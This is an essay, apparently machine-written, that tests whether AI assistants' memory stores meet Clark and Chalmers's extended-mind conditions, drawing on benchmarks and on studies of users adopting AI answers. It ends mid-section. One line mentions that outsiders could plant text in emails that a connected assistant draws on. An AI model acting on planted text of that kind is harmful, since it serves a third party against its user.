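# AI assistants with memory as part of the mind: the conditions for extended cognition and the integrity of the person

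## Otto's notebook and the conditions for an extended mind

The extended mind thesis is the claim that things outside the body can be literal parts of a person's mind when they play the right role in her thought and action. In its best-known statement, *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook could hold some of its owner's beliefs in the same sense that a brain does. Philosophers have argued about the notebook ever since. The dispute now has a practical side because many AI assistants, programs that converse with people and carry out tasks for them, keep lasting records about their users and bring up those records in later conversations, sometimes unasked. Whether such a system could be part of somebody's mind depends on the conditions in the 1998 argument, which require much more than usefulness.

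### Beliefs at rest

At any moment a person is thinking of very few of the things she believes. Philosophers call a belief occurrent while she is thinking of it. A dispositional belief is one she holds without now thinking of it, such as where a familiar museum is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains the term through ordinary dispositions, such as that of salt to dissolve in water. Salt has this disposition even when there is no water nearby, because it would dissolve if it were put in water. In the same way, a sleeping woman still believes that the museum is on a certain street, because she would head for that street if she woke up and wanted to go to the museum.

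A functionalist explains what her belief is while she is asleep by describing what it does. The same encyclopedia's *Functionalism* (2004) defines functionalism as the doctrine that a state is a thought, a desire or a pain because of the role it plays in the system it belongs to, whatever it is made of. The article on belief compares this to a hard drive, which may be plastic or steel and may use magnetic tape or lasers, but is a hard drive because of how it interacts with the computer. Roughly, looking at a red shirt in good light typically produces the belief that it is red, and a belief about how to get something, combined with a desire for it, typically produces an intention to act. This description doesn't mention neurons, and Clark and Chalmers make use of that omission.

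### Tetris and the parity principle

Before discussing belief, Clark and Chalmers consider the video game Tetris, in which shapes fall down a screen and the player turns them to fit the wall building up at the bottom. She can turn a shape in her imagination, or she can press a key and watch it turn. *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action* (Kirsh and Maglio, 1994) gives times for both methods. A quarter turn on the screen takes as little as 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the key, so about 300 in all. The same turn in the head takes an estimated 800 to 1,200 milliseconds, which Clark and Chalmers round to 1,000. The mental figure is rough, because it comes from a pilot test in which only three players judged whether pairs of shapes matched, but the gap is wide enough that a fair amount of error would not close it.

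Players also turned shapes more often than was needed to place them. Sometimes they pressed the key before the whole shape had come into view, and they were more likely to do this when the visible part left both the shape and its position ambiguous than when only the shape was in doubt. Turning a shape this early makes sense as a way of finding out what it is, since the player doesn't yet know enough to put it in place. Kirsh and Maglio call such moves epistemic actions, meaning physical actions whose main function is to make thinking quicker, less demanding of memory or less prone to error.

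Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player with a brain implant that rotates the image as fast as the key does. They stipulate that the implant performs the same computation as the key and the screen, and ask why, if the implant's work is part of her thinking, the work of the key and the screen is not. In *Memento's Revenge*, a later reply to critics, Clark adds a Martian born with such circuitry, whose fast rotations everyone would readily class as mental. The lesson of these cases is the parity principle: if a part of the world does a job that we would call cognitive without hesitation if it happened inside a head, then that part of the world is part of the cognitive process while it does the job.

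The principle stops a critic from dismissing the screen merely because it is outside the skull, since the importance of the skull is what is in dispute. The critic can still object that the player leaves the rotate key behind when she leaves the console, but takes her imagination home with her. Clark and Chalmers have some sympathy with this objection. They concede that a resource which comes and goes is a poor candidate for the core of anybody's mind, but reply that a resource outside the body need not come and go. An engineer might wear a slide rule on his belt wherever he goes. Their main example is a man who does something similar with a notebook.

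### Inga and Otto

Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. She thinks for a moment, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he carries a notebook everywhere, writes down whatever he learns, and looks things up in it when he needs them. When he hears about the same exhibition, he finds the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street.

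Clark and Chalmers do not set their argument out in steps, but it comes apart fairly cleanly:

1. Inga believes that the museum is on 53rd Street before she calls the address to mind.
2. The information in her memory counts as a belief because of its role: it is there when she needs it, and together with her wish to see the exhibition it explains where she walks.
3. The address in the notebook plays the same role for Otto.
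4. A place inside or outside the skull makes no difference to whether information is a belief, unless it makes a difference to that role.
5. So Otto believes that the museum is on 53rd Street before he opens the notebook, and the entry on the page is part of what that belief consists in.

Anyone who denies the first premise has to say that people believe only what they are thinking at the moment, which would rule out nearly everything Inga knows. Clark and Chalmers call this view extreme, though they allow that it may be the most consistent way to resist their argument. The second and fourth premises rely on functionalism, so a reader who thinks that a belief needs a particular kind of brain state will reject them. Clark accepts the functionalist label but not the behaviourist one, because he cares about how the information stands ready to guide reasoning, including reasoning that never shows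 in Otto's behaviour.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is also the one that changes from device to device. Clark admits that the two roles differ, since brain memories shift and merge while nobody attends to them, whereas ink stays as it was. He requires only a coarse likeness, in which a person typically trusts the information and it guides her choices and reasoning in roughly the usual ways. He also says that he has no further argument for anyone whose intuitions differ. Two careful people could therefore look at the same notebook and disagree about whether it plays the same role as memory in the brain.

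Clark says the most common response to the story is that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook, and comes to believe that the museum is on 53rd Street only when he looks it up. Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step" and asks why nobody describes Inga the same way, as believing that her memory holds the address and then consulting it. The extra step doesn't help explain why she walks to 53rd Street, and she ordinarily uses her memory without thinking about it. After years with the notebook, Otto uses it the same way. This reply works for Otto as Clark describes him, but it is weaker for someone who stops to wonder what is in their notebook on a subject, because that person really does take the extra step.

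### Theft, showers and a slow memory

Another objection is that Otto could lose the information if a thief took his notebook. But Inga could also lose a belief if a surgeon tampered with her brain or she drank too much, and that possibility does not show that she never had it.

One objection is that Otto cannot consult his notebook in the shower or in the dark. Clark and Chalmers reply that Inga's belief does not vanish whenever she falls asleep. They think the information needs to be easy to get in most of the situations where it would be relevant. They agree that there might be a problem if the notebook were often missing in those situations, since its entries could no longer guide what Otto does.

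Otto also retrieves information more slowly than Inga, because he has to leaf through pages while her memory has a fast connection to the rest of her thinking. Clark and Chalmers introduce Lucy, a friend of Inga's whose brain memory has only a slow, narrow link to her other mental processes, because of unusual biology or a past accident. Lucy takes longer to come up with the address, but she clearly believes that the museum is on 53rd Street. But if she had to struggle for the address and often failed, or needed a psychotherapist to bring it out, Clark and Chalmers would hesitate to say that she believed it.

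All three replies point out that the brain has a fault similar to the notebook's. That is enough to refute a critic who demands perfect access. It also sets a standard, because Inga's hangovers would not justify counting a device as part of the mind if it were far more fragile or far harder to consult than ordinary memory.

### The four conditions

Clark and Chalmers decline to give a general rule for what, besides a notebook, can hold beliefs. Instead, they list four features of Otto's case that make it natural to speak of belief there. Later writers have used the list as a test. The quoted words in the labels below are Clark and Chalmers's.

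- **The constancy condition.** The notebook is "a constant in Otto's life": where its information would be relevant, "he will rarely take action without consulting it".
- **The availability condition.** The information in the notebook is "directly available without difficulty".
- **Automatic endorsement.** "Upon retrieving information from the notebook he automatically endorses it", which is to say that he accepts it without first checking.
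- **Past endorsement.** The information "has been consciously endorsed at some point in the past", and it is in the notebook "as a consequence of this endorsement".

Clark and Chalmers doubt whether past endorsement is necessary. They suggest that people may acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering without ever consciously accepting them. They say the other three features "certainly play a crucial role".

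For Clark and Chalmers, the word "belief" fits a case less well as it loses these features, but no fixed number of them is required. Their example is a Filofax, a paper organiser. If its owner rarely acts on relevant matters without looking in it, it is close to Otto's notebook. If she often acts without looking, or answers "I don't know" to questions it could settle, its contents count less clearly among her beliefs. In between, there may be no fact of the matter, or the answer may depend on the standards of whoever is asking. In the 1990s, they thought the Internet would probably fail on several counts except for people unusually reliant on computers, good with them and trusting of them, an exception that covers many more people today.

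Clark and Chalmers say the store could also be another person. In an unusually interdependent couple, one partner could do for the other what the notebook does for Otto, and a waiter might hold a regular customer's beliefs about his favourite meals. Clark and Chalmers require a high degree of trust, reliance and accessibility.

### Clark's shorter list

*Memento's Revenge* takes its title from a film about a man who cannot form new memories and relies on notes, photographs and tattoos. In the paper, Clark restates the conditions but omits past endorsement. He requires that a resource be reliably available and typically used, that its owner more or less automatically endorse the information it provides, and that she can get that information easily when she needs it. His account of endorsement is more explicit than the one in the 1998 paper. The owner should not usually scrutinize the information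 as she would another person's opinion, and should trust it about as much as a clear memory of her own. If Otto grew suspicious and began to double-check his entries, the notebook would stop counting as part of his mind.

Clark then applies the conditions to several cases. Otto's notebook and the implant meet them, but a book on a shelf at home does not, and other people rarely do. Clark says Google on a mobile phone also fails, because people do not automatically endorse what a search turns up, even though they carry the phone all day.

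Dropping the requirement of past endorsement leads to a problem that critics call cognitive bloat. A store can then hold beliefs that its owner has never encountered, as long as she would accept them on sight, and a trusting person with a large enough store would believe an enormous number of things. Chalmers replies in *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness* that requiring automatic endorsement already rules out much of the bloat, that requiring past endorsement could perhaps rule out more, and that he can accept whatever remains. He therefore keeps past endorsement available as a condition, though he and Clark both had doubts about it. The choice hardly matters for Otto, who wrote every entry himself, but it matters a great deal for any store that gains entries without its owner's approval.

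### Twin Otto and the missing condition

Clark and Chalmers imagine a twin who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards, except that some time ago he mistakenly wrote in his notebook that the museum was on 51st Street. When Twin Otto hears about the exhibition, he looks up the address and walks to 51st Street. They conclude that he believes the museum is there. Since the two men differ in their beliefs despite having identical brains, the belief cannot be wholly in the head.

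The example was also a reply to an older doctrine. Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge had already argued that two identical people can have thoughts with different contents because their surroundings differ, for instance when the stuff that each of them calls "water" is chemically different. Those twins still behave exactly alike, whereas the two Ottos end up on different streets because their notebooks differ.

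Twin Otto's false entry meets all four conditions, a point Clark and Chalmers do not dwell on. He rarely acts on such matters without the notebook, he finds the address without difficulty, he accepts it unchecked, and it is on the page because he once consciously accepted it. No condition requires the store to be accurate. Philosophers often call the constancy condition "reliability", which is misleading because the condition concerns whether the notebook is there and in use, not whether its entries are right. This is not a flaw in the theory, since Inga could misremember the address and would then have a false belief in ordinary memory. Still, the conditions measure how much a person relies on a store, so an inaccurate store can meet them as easily as an accurate one.

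### From notebooks to assistants

Chalmers has since narrowed the thesis to the claim that things outside a person can help make up her mental states when she interacts with them through perception and action, as Otto does when he looks at his notebook and writes in it. This is the claim in dispute, because even most opponents would count an outside circuit wired directly into the brain to replace a damaged part as part of the mind. Chalmers also thinks the strongest objection starts from perception and action, since they may mark the mind's natural boundary.

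The extended view is that Otto's mind includes his notebook. Its main rival, the embedded view, is that his mind stops at his body but depends heavily on the notebook. Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, prefers the embedded view as the more conservative of the two.

According to Chalmers, the philosopher Ned Block likes to say that the extended mind thesis was false when Clark and Chalmers wrote their paper in 1995 and became true when smartphones arrived. Clark's *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) applies the idea to systems that generate text and describes building hybrid thinking systems as part of human nature. An assistant with memory resembles Otto's notebook in that it is always at hand and full of facts about its owner. But Otto writes and looks up his own entries, while an assistant's software does much of the writing and selects which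 records bear on the next answer. Can such records meet the conditions that Otto's notebook meets? If they can, what happens to a person when part of her mind serves someone else's ends?

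## How an AI assistant's memory works and whether it is there when needed

Otto's notebook is a single object that he carries, writes in and reads, but an AI assistant's memory has two parts, the records the assistant keeps about a user between conversations and the process that selects some of them for each new answer. The selection matters as much as the records, because the language model that writes the answers ordinarily carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. It works on the text in its context window, the stretch of text it can process at one time, so a remark from last month can affect today's answer only if software puts it back into that window.

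### One remark, from chat to answer

A trip to Singapore serves as the example in OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the 2026 announcement of ChatGPT's current memory system. Suppose a user who lives in California asks for help with an itinerary and mentions that she will be in Singapore for work in July. Her remark then goes through several steps:

1. The software decides whether to keep the remark. In the first version of ChatGPT's memory, from 2024, the model made a note during the conversation and usually needed a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember the trip. Since 2025 a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming has also gone through past chats and picked out such remarks without any instruction.
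2. The software stores what it has kept. The trip may become an entry of its own in a list of saved memories, or a line in a longer summary of the user, which the background process keeps rewriting. Once the trip is over, the process should change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026".
3. Some weeks later, at home, she asks for take-out that is still open. Her question triggers retrieval, a search for stored text that bears on it. A common method converts the question and each stored passage into lists of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then picks the closest few.
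4. The software puts the selected text into the context window next to her question.
5. The model writes an answer from everything in the window.

OpenAI shows two possible answers to the same take-out question. With an up-to-date memory, the model suggests restaurants near the user's home in Portola Valley. With an outdated one, it suggests places that deliver in Singapore, where it is 5:19 on a Sunday morning.

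The user sees her own message and the final answer, and usually little of what happens in between. Retrieval doesn't happen for every message. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT looks for relevant context "when it is likely to improve a response". Claude, Anthropic's assistant, saves separate topics during the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude can also search old chats on paid plans when the user asks, and the search appears in the conversation.

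### What users can see and change

Many people have an AI assistant whose memory was turned on without their asking. Anthropic turns memory on by default for individual accounts, free or paid, and leaves it off for organisations until an owner enables it. Google turned on learning from past chats by default when it brought the feature to Gemini users in Canada. Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence* reports that this setting is on even for people who decline Gemini's wider personalisation. OpenAI's help page gives a default only for regulated workplaces such as healthcare, where the newest version of memory is off by default.

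All three companies let users inspect and correct stored memories, but the controls differ. Google offers a summary of what Gemini has gathered (Google, 2026). Anthropic has shown users all of Claude's stored memories "topic by topic" since August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026).

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
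|---|---|---|---|
| What the user can see | A summary that may leave out details; on some accounts a list of saved memories; sources under some answers | Every topic in the memory, with links to old chats that an answer refers to | A summary |
| How she can change it | Edit the summary or a saved memory, or correct it in a chat | Edit a topic, or correct it in a chat | Add or correct details in the summary |
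| How she can remove a fact | Delete the saved memory, the chat where it came up, and any file or app connection that holds it | Delete the topic; deleting the chat leaves the topic in place | Delete the chats, and disconnect any app that holds it |

Removing a fact from an AI assistant's memory takes more work than tearing a page out of a notebook. With Gemini, the user has to disconnect the app that contains the fact and also delete the past chats that mention it. Google explains that if she does only one of these, Gemini may still find the fact in the other place. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option makes the assistant less likely to bring the matter up but leaves the original source in place.

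### Who can write in the store

Write access is the ability to add, change or delete what a store contains. With assistant memory, several parties have some of it:

- Users can add entries by asking, and can correct or delete them.
- The model or a background process adds and rewrites entries without a request.
- The provider decides what the software may keep, and can convert or delete the whole store. Anthropic, for example, leaves out health, religion and politics unless the user opts in, and keeps out government ID numbers even if she asks for them.
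- Employers and parents hold some of the switches. When the owner of an organisation's account turns memory off, Anthropic deletes the entries of every member, although the owner cannot read or edit them one by one. OpenAI lets parents manage memory settings on a teenager's linked account.
- People who write to the user contribute text through connected apps. ChatGPT can draw on Gmail, so an answer may reflect something that a friend or a shop put in an email, and an outsider could plant text there on purpose.
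- Another company's assistant can supply a ready-made profile. Google's *Make the switch* describes the procedure: the user pastes a prompt from Google into her old assistant, copies the profile it generates, and pastes that into Gemini.

Google's demonstration of the import shows a sample profile titled "User Onboarding Memory Log". Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, points out that software, not a person, assembles such a profile from asides in months of chats. The sample is a mock-up, but a real import would have this origin. The new assistant would then start with a description of the user that one company's software wrote and another's interpreted.

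Otto is the only person who writes in his notebook. Somebody else could add a line, but would have to get hold of the book and imitate his handwriting. He can also read all of it, whereas OpenAI warns that the sources listed under an answer may not include everything that shaped it. None of the four conditions requires that only the user can write to the memory, though, and the brain doesn't guarantee this either, since other people's stories can become part of what Inga seems to remember. The difference is one of scale, because a company can convert all of an assistant's memories to a new format over a weekend and nobody can do that to Inga's.

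### How many entries users asked for

Dash, Das and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, measured how often ChatGPT saves memories without being asked. They recruited 80 regular users who had obtained their own data under European privacy law and donated it for research. The data held 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the 80 users. The team searched the message that led to each entry for wording such as "remember", "save" or "forget". Only 84 of the messages, or 4%, contained such a request. As far as the search could detect, ChatGPT created the other 96% of the entries without one.

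Users probably requested a somewhat larger share of the entries than the word search found. The search misses requests that use other words, and the trigger words the paper lists are English, while more than 60% of the participants lived in Europe. But even if the search missed as many requests as it found, users would have asked for fewer than one entry in ten.

The study also tested whether the entries were faithful to what people had written, and reports that 84% were directly grounded in users' text. That figure calls for some caution because it measures how many of an entry's words occur in the user's history, including earlier memories. It drops to 47% when the entry is compared only with the message that triggered it. Shared words are also weak evidence of shared meaning.

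In a second, more informative test, Dash and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o rate how well each entry followed from the user's history. It classed 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the low ratings were unfair because the model had no access to files that users had uploaded, but others were deserved. For example, one participant wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and the software stored "User likes Nirvana." That is a reasonable guess, but the user might have wanted the list for a friend or a party. Taken at face value, the ratings imply that about 185 entries had weak support or none, more than twice the number that users had asked the software to store.

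About half of the entries (52%) contained psychological information, most often a desire. One of the paper's examples records that a user fears failure, particularly about major career decisions. Otto might conceivably record that about himself, but he would have to write it down himself.

The study covers the older list of separate entries. Counting requests makes less sense for a summary that a background process rewrites, because one line may combine remarks from a dozen chats.

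### Having a store and consulting it

The constancy condition requires a memory store to be both present and regularly used. Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, separate these requirements in a study of language agents, programs in which a model works through a task in many steps. Their subject is the agent's own extended memory, but the distinction also applies to a person's. Availability and speed are properties of the store, while consulting it and accepting what it returns depend on how the agent works, which Khan and Lipizzi call the loop.

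They turn speed into a budget. Let each step of reasoning take *r* seconds and each lookup *c* seconds, and let memory use at most a share β of the total time. Then *f* lookups per step fit the budget only if *fc* ≤ β(*r* + *fc*), so the largest affordable number is

*f*<sub>max</sub> = β/(1 − β) × *r*/*c*.

Suppose an agent takes one second per step and can use a tenth of that time for memory. If the store runs inside the agent's own program and a small local model converts text into numbers, the agent can make about 953 lookups per step. If the store is in the cloud and the conversion also happens over the network, each lookup takes about 312 milliseconds. The agent can then make only 0.36 lookups per step, so it has to choose when to use them.

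A fast store can still fail to return facts it holds. In a trip-planning task, agents with a short context window and no store recalled none of five facts. With a fast store, they recalled 3.6 to 4.8 on average, depending on the model. They wrote up to 17 items to the store but read from it only once per run, and that reading returned at most eight items. Every fact they missed was in the store but not in the results of that reading. When Khan and Lipizzi added a check that stopped duplicates from taking up space in the results, the averages rose to between 4.8 and 5.

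A person with an assistant depends on two such habits. The assistant's software has to look in the records, and the person has to turn to the assistant. Speed is seldom a problem, since Clark and Chalmers already allow Lucy a slow memory. By Khan and Lipizzi's measure, Otto's notebook counts as extended long-term memory but is too slow for working memory, because finding a page takes longer than a step of thought. The same is true of an assistant that takes a few seconds to reply.

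### Does the memory stay?

Providers' usage figures don't show whether people have the habit. OpenAI says ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, but a person could chat every day and still make most of her decisions without the assistant. The condition concerns the share of relevant occasions on which she acts without it, and only a record of her decisions would show that. A few people are clearly very dependent on the assistant. Dash and colleagues print an entry describing a user who "relies heavily on advice and recommendations from ChatGPT" because doctors are hard to reach and money is short. But the software generated that description, and it mentions reliance on advice rather than memory.

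It is easier to judge whether the store itself remains available. A short outage is no more of an objection than Inga's being unable to use her memory while she sleeps. An outage of several days would be more serious, because the user would lose both the records and the means of reading them. An exported copy would help, and Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* explains how to make one. However, a text file on a laptop is closer to the book on the shelf that Clark excluded.

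When a provider retires a model, the records can survive while the software that selects and interprets them changes. The user may then get different information from the same records, as Otto might if someone else began reading his notebook to him.

Updates to an assistant's memory system can lose records. When Anthropic moved its users to a new version of memory in 2026, it acknowledged that Claude might have forgotten something, and it let users export their old memory until September 9 and paste back whatever was missing. SiliconANGLE dates the announcement of the new memory to August 25, about two weeks before that deadline. To use this remedy, a person had to notice that something was missing, which is hard for someone who relied on the system to remember it.

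Google deletes a user's Gemini activity after 18 months unless she chooses another period. Gemini personalises its answers by referring to chats in that activity, so under the default setting it presumably can't use a remark she made two years ago. If she also saved the remark as an instruction, it stays until she deletes it.

OpenAI annoyed some of its most dependent users when it replaced the list of saved memories with a summary. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on the company's forum, one of them calls the change "really disruptive". This user had treated saved memories as "a lightweight configuration layer", a set of standing instructions for every conversation, and had chosen ChatGPT over its rivals largely for that reason. The user had the habit that the constancy condition requires, but OpenAI changed the store that the habit relied on.

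The provider can also fail. Character.AI, whose chatbots many people used as companions, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, and in early December a buyer won its platform at auction, subject to court approval. The company said that the service would keep running and that users' data would move with it, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. An adult user might notice no interruption when a different company took over the provider's write access, whereas Otto would know if a thief had taken his notebook.

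### Does the right record come up?

Under the availability condition, a user can access a record in two ways. She can open the settings page and read any entry listed there, much as Otto reads his notebook. More often, she relies on the assistant to use the right record in its answer, and researchers have built many benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, to measure how well assistants do this.

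Whether an assistant can recall something depends largely on how its memory is stored. In an example from *AgentMemBench* (2026), a user mentions a book she wants to read in the first session, then asks in the ninth which book it was. A system that keeps only the most recent part of the conversation replies that it has no information. A system that searches by similarity finds her original remark. A system that stores a summary of each session also finds the title, but only because the summary happened to include it.

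*Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (2026) uses two current memory tests. LongMemEval-S has 500 questions, each with its own conversation history. The system has to extract facts, combine information from several sessions, track updates, reason about dates, and decline to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer. BEAM-100K has 20 questions about each of 20 conversations and also tests whether the system can summarize and follow the user's preferences.

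Very high scores on such tests need checking. *Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory* (2026) describes an outside audit of MemPalace, a memory system whose makers had advertised scores of 100% on LongMemEval and on LoCoMo, an older test. The system got its LoCoMo score by retrieving 50 passages per question, in effect the entire conversation, so the score did not show that it could find the relevant passages. With ten passages, the basic search scored 60.3% at finding the evidence. *CueMem* (2026) reports a more ordinary result, in which plain retrieval led to correct answers on 74.3% of LoCoMo's questions. The rate was 79.7% for questions that need one piece of evidence and 68.8% for those that need several.

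OpenAI's own tests of ChatGPT suggest a similar level and quick progress. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, adherence to the user's preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy as time passes from 52.2% to 75.1%. The 2026 system still missed about one fact in six, and got about one question in four wrong when the answer depended on the passage of time.

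*STALE* (2026) tests whether a system detects that a stored memory is no longer true. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 55.2%, even though it had the full dialogue history in its context window. Its scores on the six parts of the test ranged from 14% to 92%. These results are from May 2026, and newer models may well do better.

Not every outdated answer is a failure of availability. A user who moves house and never mentions it can still get at her old address in the store, just as Twin Otto could easily get at his wrong one. But if she has told the assistant her new address and it still gives the old one, availability has failed in the full sense, because the new address is in the store and she can't get it.

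Outdated records seem to do further damage when they are retrieved. In *Fortunate Recall* (2026), researchers gave a model the ten stored facts that each memory system had ranked highest and told it to answer from those facts alone. The model made something up in 72–78% of cases when at least one of the ten was outdated, compared with 18–30% when none was. The paper treats the outdated facts as the cause, which is plausible, but the comparison groups questions by what the systems retrieved, and questions about things that have changed may be harder for other reasons. Even without outdated facts, the model answered correctly in only 20–25% of cases.

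Most benchmarks test an assistant's memory with direct questions about facts. In real conversations people often don't ask, and the assistant has to notice unprompted that something it has stored is relevant. *MemUse* (2026) compares the two situations. Each test case has earlier sessions followed by a new message to which they are relevant, and the study also tests the same facts with direct questions. In one set of 72 replies to the new messages, 28 were generic and ignored the earlier sessions, and another 19 reflected only their gist.

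*MemTrace* (2026) reaches a compatible result by testing single facts about a user with different kinds of question. Systems that read the whole history did well on recent facts and worse on older ones. When systems failed, the evidence was retrievable about ten times as often as it was missing. Khan and Lipizzi's agents had full stores but failed at a different point, because their single reading never surfaced the fact. In both studies, though, better record-keeping would have prevented few of the failures.

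### Facts, summaries and inferred traits

How well an assistant meets the two conditions depends a good deal on what kind of thing it has stored.

A plain fact, such as which camera a user owns, comes closest to an entry in Otto's notebook. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* advises people to use saved memories for anything ChatGPT should always keep in mind. A user who does this, leaves memory on and regularly turns to the assistant for such facts meets the constancy condition about as well as the devoted Filofax owner, as long as the provider doesn't change or delete the saved memories. If a fact is stable, it is also readily available, because she can ask for it directly or look it up in the list. For facts that change, such as an address or a job, availability is doubtful, and she gets no warning when it fails.

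Summaries do worse because the software keeps rewriting them. A summary may be present in her life every day, but no particular sentence in it is, so she cannot count on a given detail surviving until she needs it. That doesn't disqualify summaries outright, since memories in the brain also change without attention. For a heavy user, the gist of her projects and tastes meets both conditions, but most of the details behind it do not.

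An inferred trait such as "User likes Nirvana" fails the constancy condition because the user never consults it, even though it could affect every music recommendation she gets for years. If she wonders whether she likes Nirvana, she thinks about the songs. The entry also fails the availability condition, because she can't look for something she doesn't know exists, and a summary may leave it out. Plenty of things in Inga's brain also influence her without being consulted, but that makes the entry like a habit or a bias, and the argument about the notebook concerned beliefs. If the user found the entry and started to rely on it, it could meet both conditions. It would then matter a great deal whether she had any reason to accept it.

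## Whether users endorse what the assistant recalls

Otto reads in his notebook that the museum is on 53rd Street and sets off without questioning the entry. Clark compares this automatic endorsement to trusting one's own clear memory rather than another person's opinion.

People can act on an answer without accepting it in this sense. A traveller whose assistant gives her a gate number may start walking while she still doubts it. If she checks the departures board first, she can come to believe the number without endorsing it automatically. She can also accept an answer immediately and believe it firmly without good reason. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues report in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that in March 2023 one of them asked Google and ChatGPT for the date of the *Mona Lisa*. Google correctly gave 1503, and ChatGPT gave 1802. The researchers argue that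 smooth conversation with a chatbot, and a habit of treating it as something like a person, can lead some users to trust it too much. The condition doesn't require justification, so a user who took 1802 on trust would have endorsed it as automatically as one who trusted 1503.

It also matters whether the user is accepting a recalled fact or a new recommendation. Suppose she asks which lens to buy, and the assistant reminds her which camera she owns and recommends a lens to fit it. She supplied the fact about her camera and can check it against her own memory or the camera itself. But no record contained the recommendation before she asked, so it cannot have been a belief she already held, however readily she accepts it. It could at most be part of an extended process of reasoning, like rotating the shapes on screen in Tetris.

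Often the recalled fact doesn't appear in the answer. When ChatGPT suggests take-out near Portola Valley, it uses a record of where the user lives, but she sees only restaurants. If she orders dinner, she has accepted the suggestion, but that hardly means she has endorsed the record. She would notice if the restaurants were in Singapore, but probably not if the assistant had guessed wrong about her taste in food.

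### How often people adopt an AI's answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, which is close to automatic endorsement. They gave people seven puzzles, each with a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Some participants could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o about each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time.

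The first study took place in a university laboratory with 359 people. The 238 who had the chatbot opened it for a little over half of the puzzles. The second study, with 485 people, gave some of them only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, with 450 people, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned at once whether they were right. The table shows how often people who consulted the chatbot gave its answer as their own.

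| Study and condition | Adopted a right answer | Adopted a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1: laboratory | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| 2: no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| 2: 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| 3: no reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| 3: reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

The figures for wrong answers overstate the chatbot's influence. In the first study, people without it got 54% of the puzzles wrong, presumably often with the same tempting answer, so some of those who "followed" the chatbot would have made the mistake alone. Accuracy is a better guide. It was 45.8% for people without the chatbot and, for people who had it, 71.0% on puzzles where it was set to be right and 31.5% where it was set to be wrong. The 14-point drop when the chatbot was wrong is still large, especially since participants didn't open it for almost half of the puzzles.

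Some participants who adopted an answer may have read the explanation, thought about it and found it convincing. If people had examined nothing, they should have adopted right and wrong answers about equally often, but in the first study the rates differed by 13 points. Under time pressure, there was no sign that people were telling right answers from wrong ones. With rewards and feedback, the difference grew to about 35 points, though people still adopted more than half of the wrong answers they saw. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists an experiment that looked more closely at what users do with a faulty answer, recording whether they copied, added to, edited or corrected the AI's text.

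The averages also include people who hardly used the chatbot. In the second study, 170 of the 485 participants opened it once or never, and their accuracy didn't depend reliably on whether the chatbot was right. Participants who reported more trust in AI were more likely to use the chatbot and to adopt its answers.

Shaw and Nave designed their puzzles to mislead, but people also adopt wrong answers from an AI when the question has no tempting wrong answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with a total of 3,132 people. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian cartoon, because the AI they used nearly always got these wrong. Participants could decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without the AI declined 36% of the time, and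 people who could ask it declined 6%.

In the third experiment, access to the AI also raised participants' confidence from about 30 to 76 out of 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. This suggests that many participants believed the AI's answers and were not just typing them in to finish. When a right answer earned ten cents and a wrong one lost ten, people asked the AI slightly less often, but those with access to it were almost as confident as before. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, as an assistant's recollections sometimes do. When no money was at stake, only 1% of responses were "I don't know", compared with 35% without the AI.

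Clark and Chalmers thought a Filofax was less clearly part of its owner's mind if she said "I don't know" to questions she could answer by checking it. In a study by Marcoccia and colleagues, participants almost stopped saying "I don't know" within one short session with an adviser that was nearly always wrong.

### What a short session can show about years of use

People might become more discerning the longer they use an assistant. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this over five conversations with the same adviser. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. Depending on the participant's group, the model was always right, right half the time or always wrong in the first four conversations. Some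 participants learned the correct answer after each conversation and others did not.

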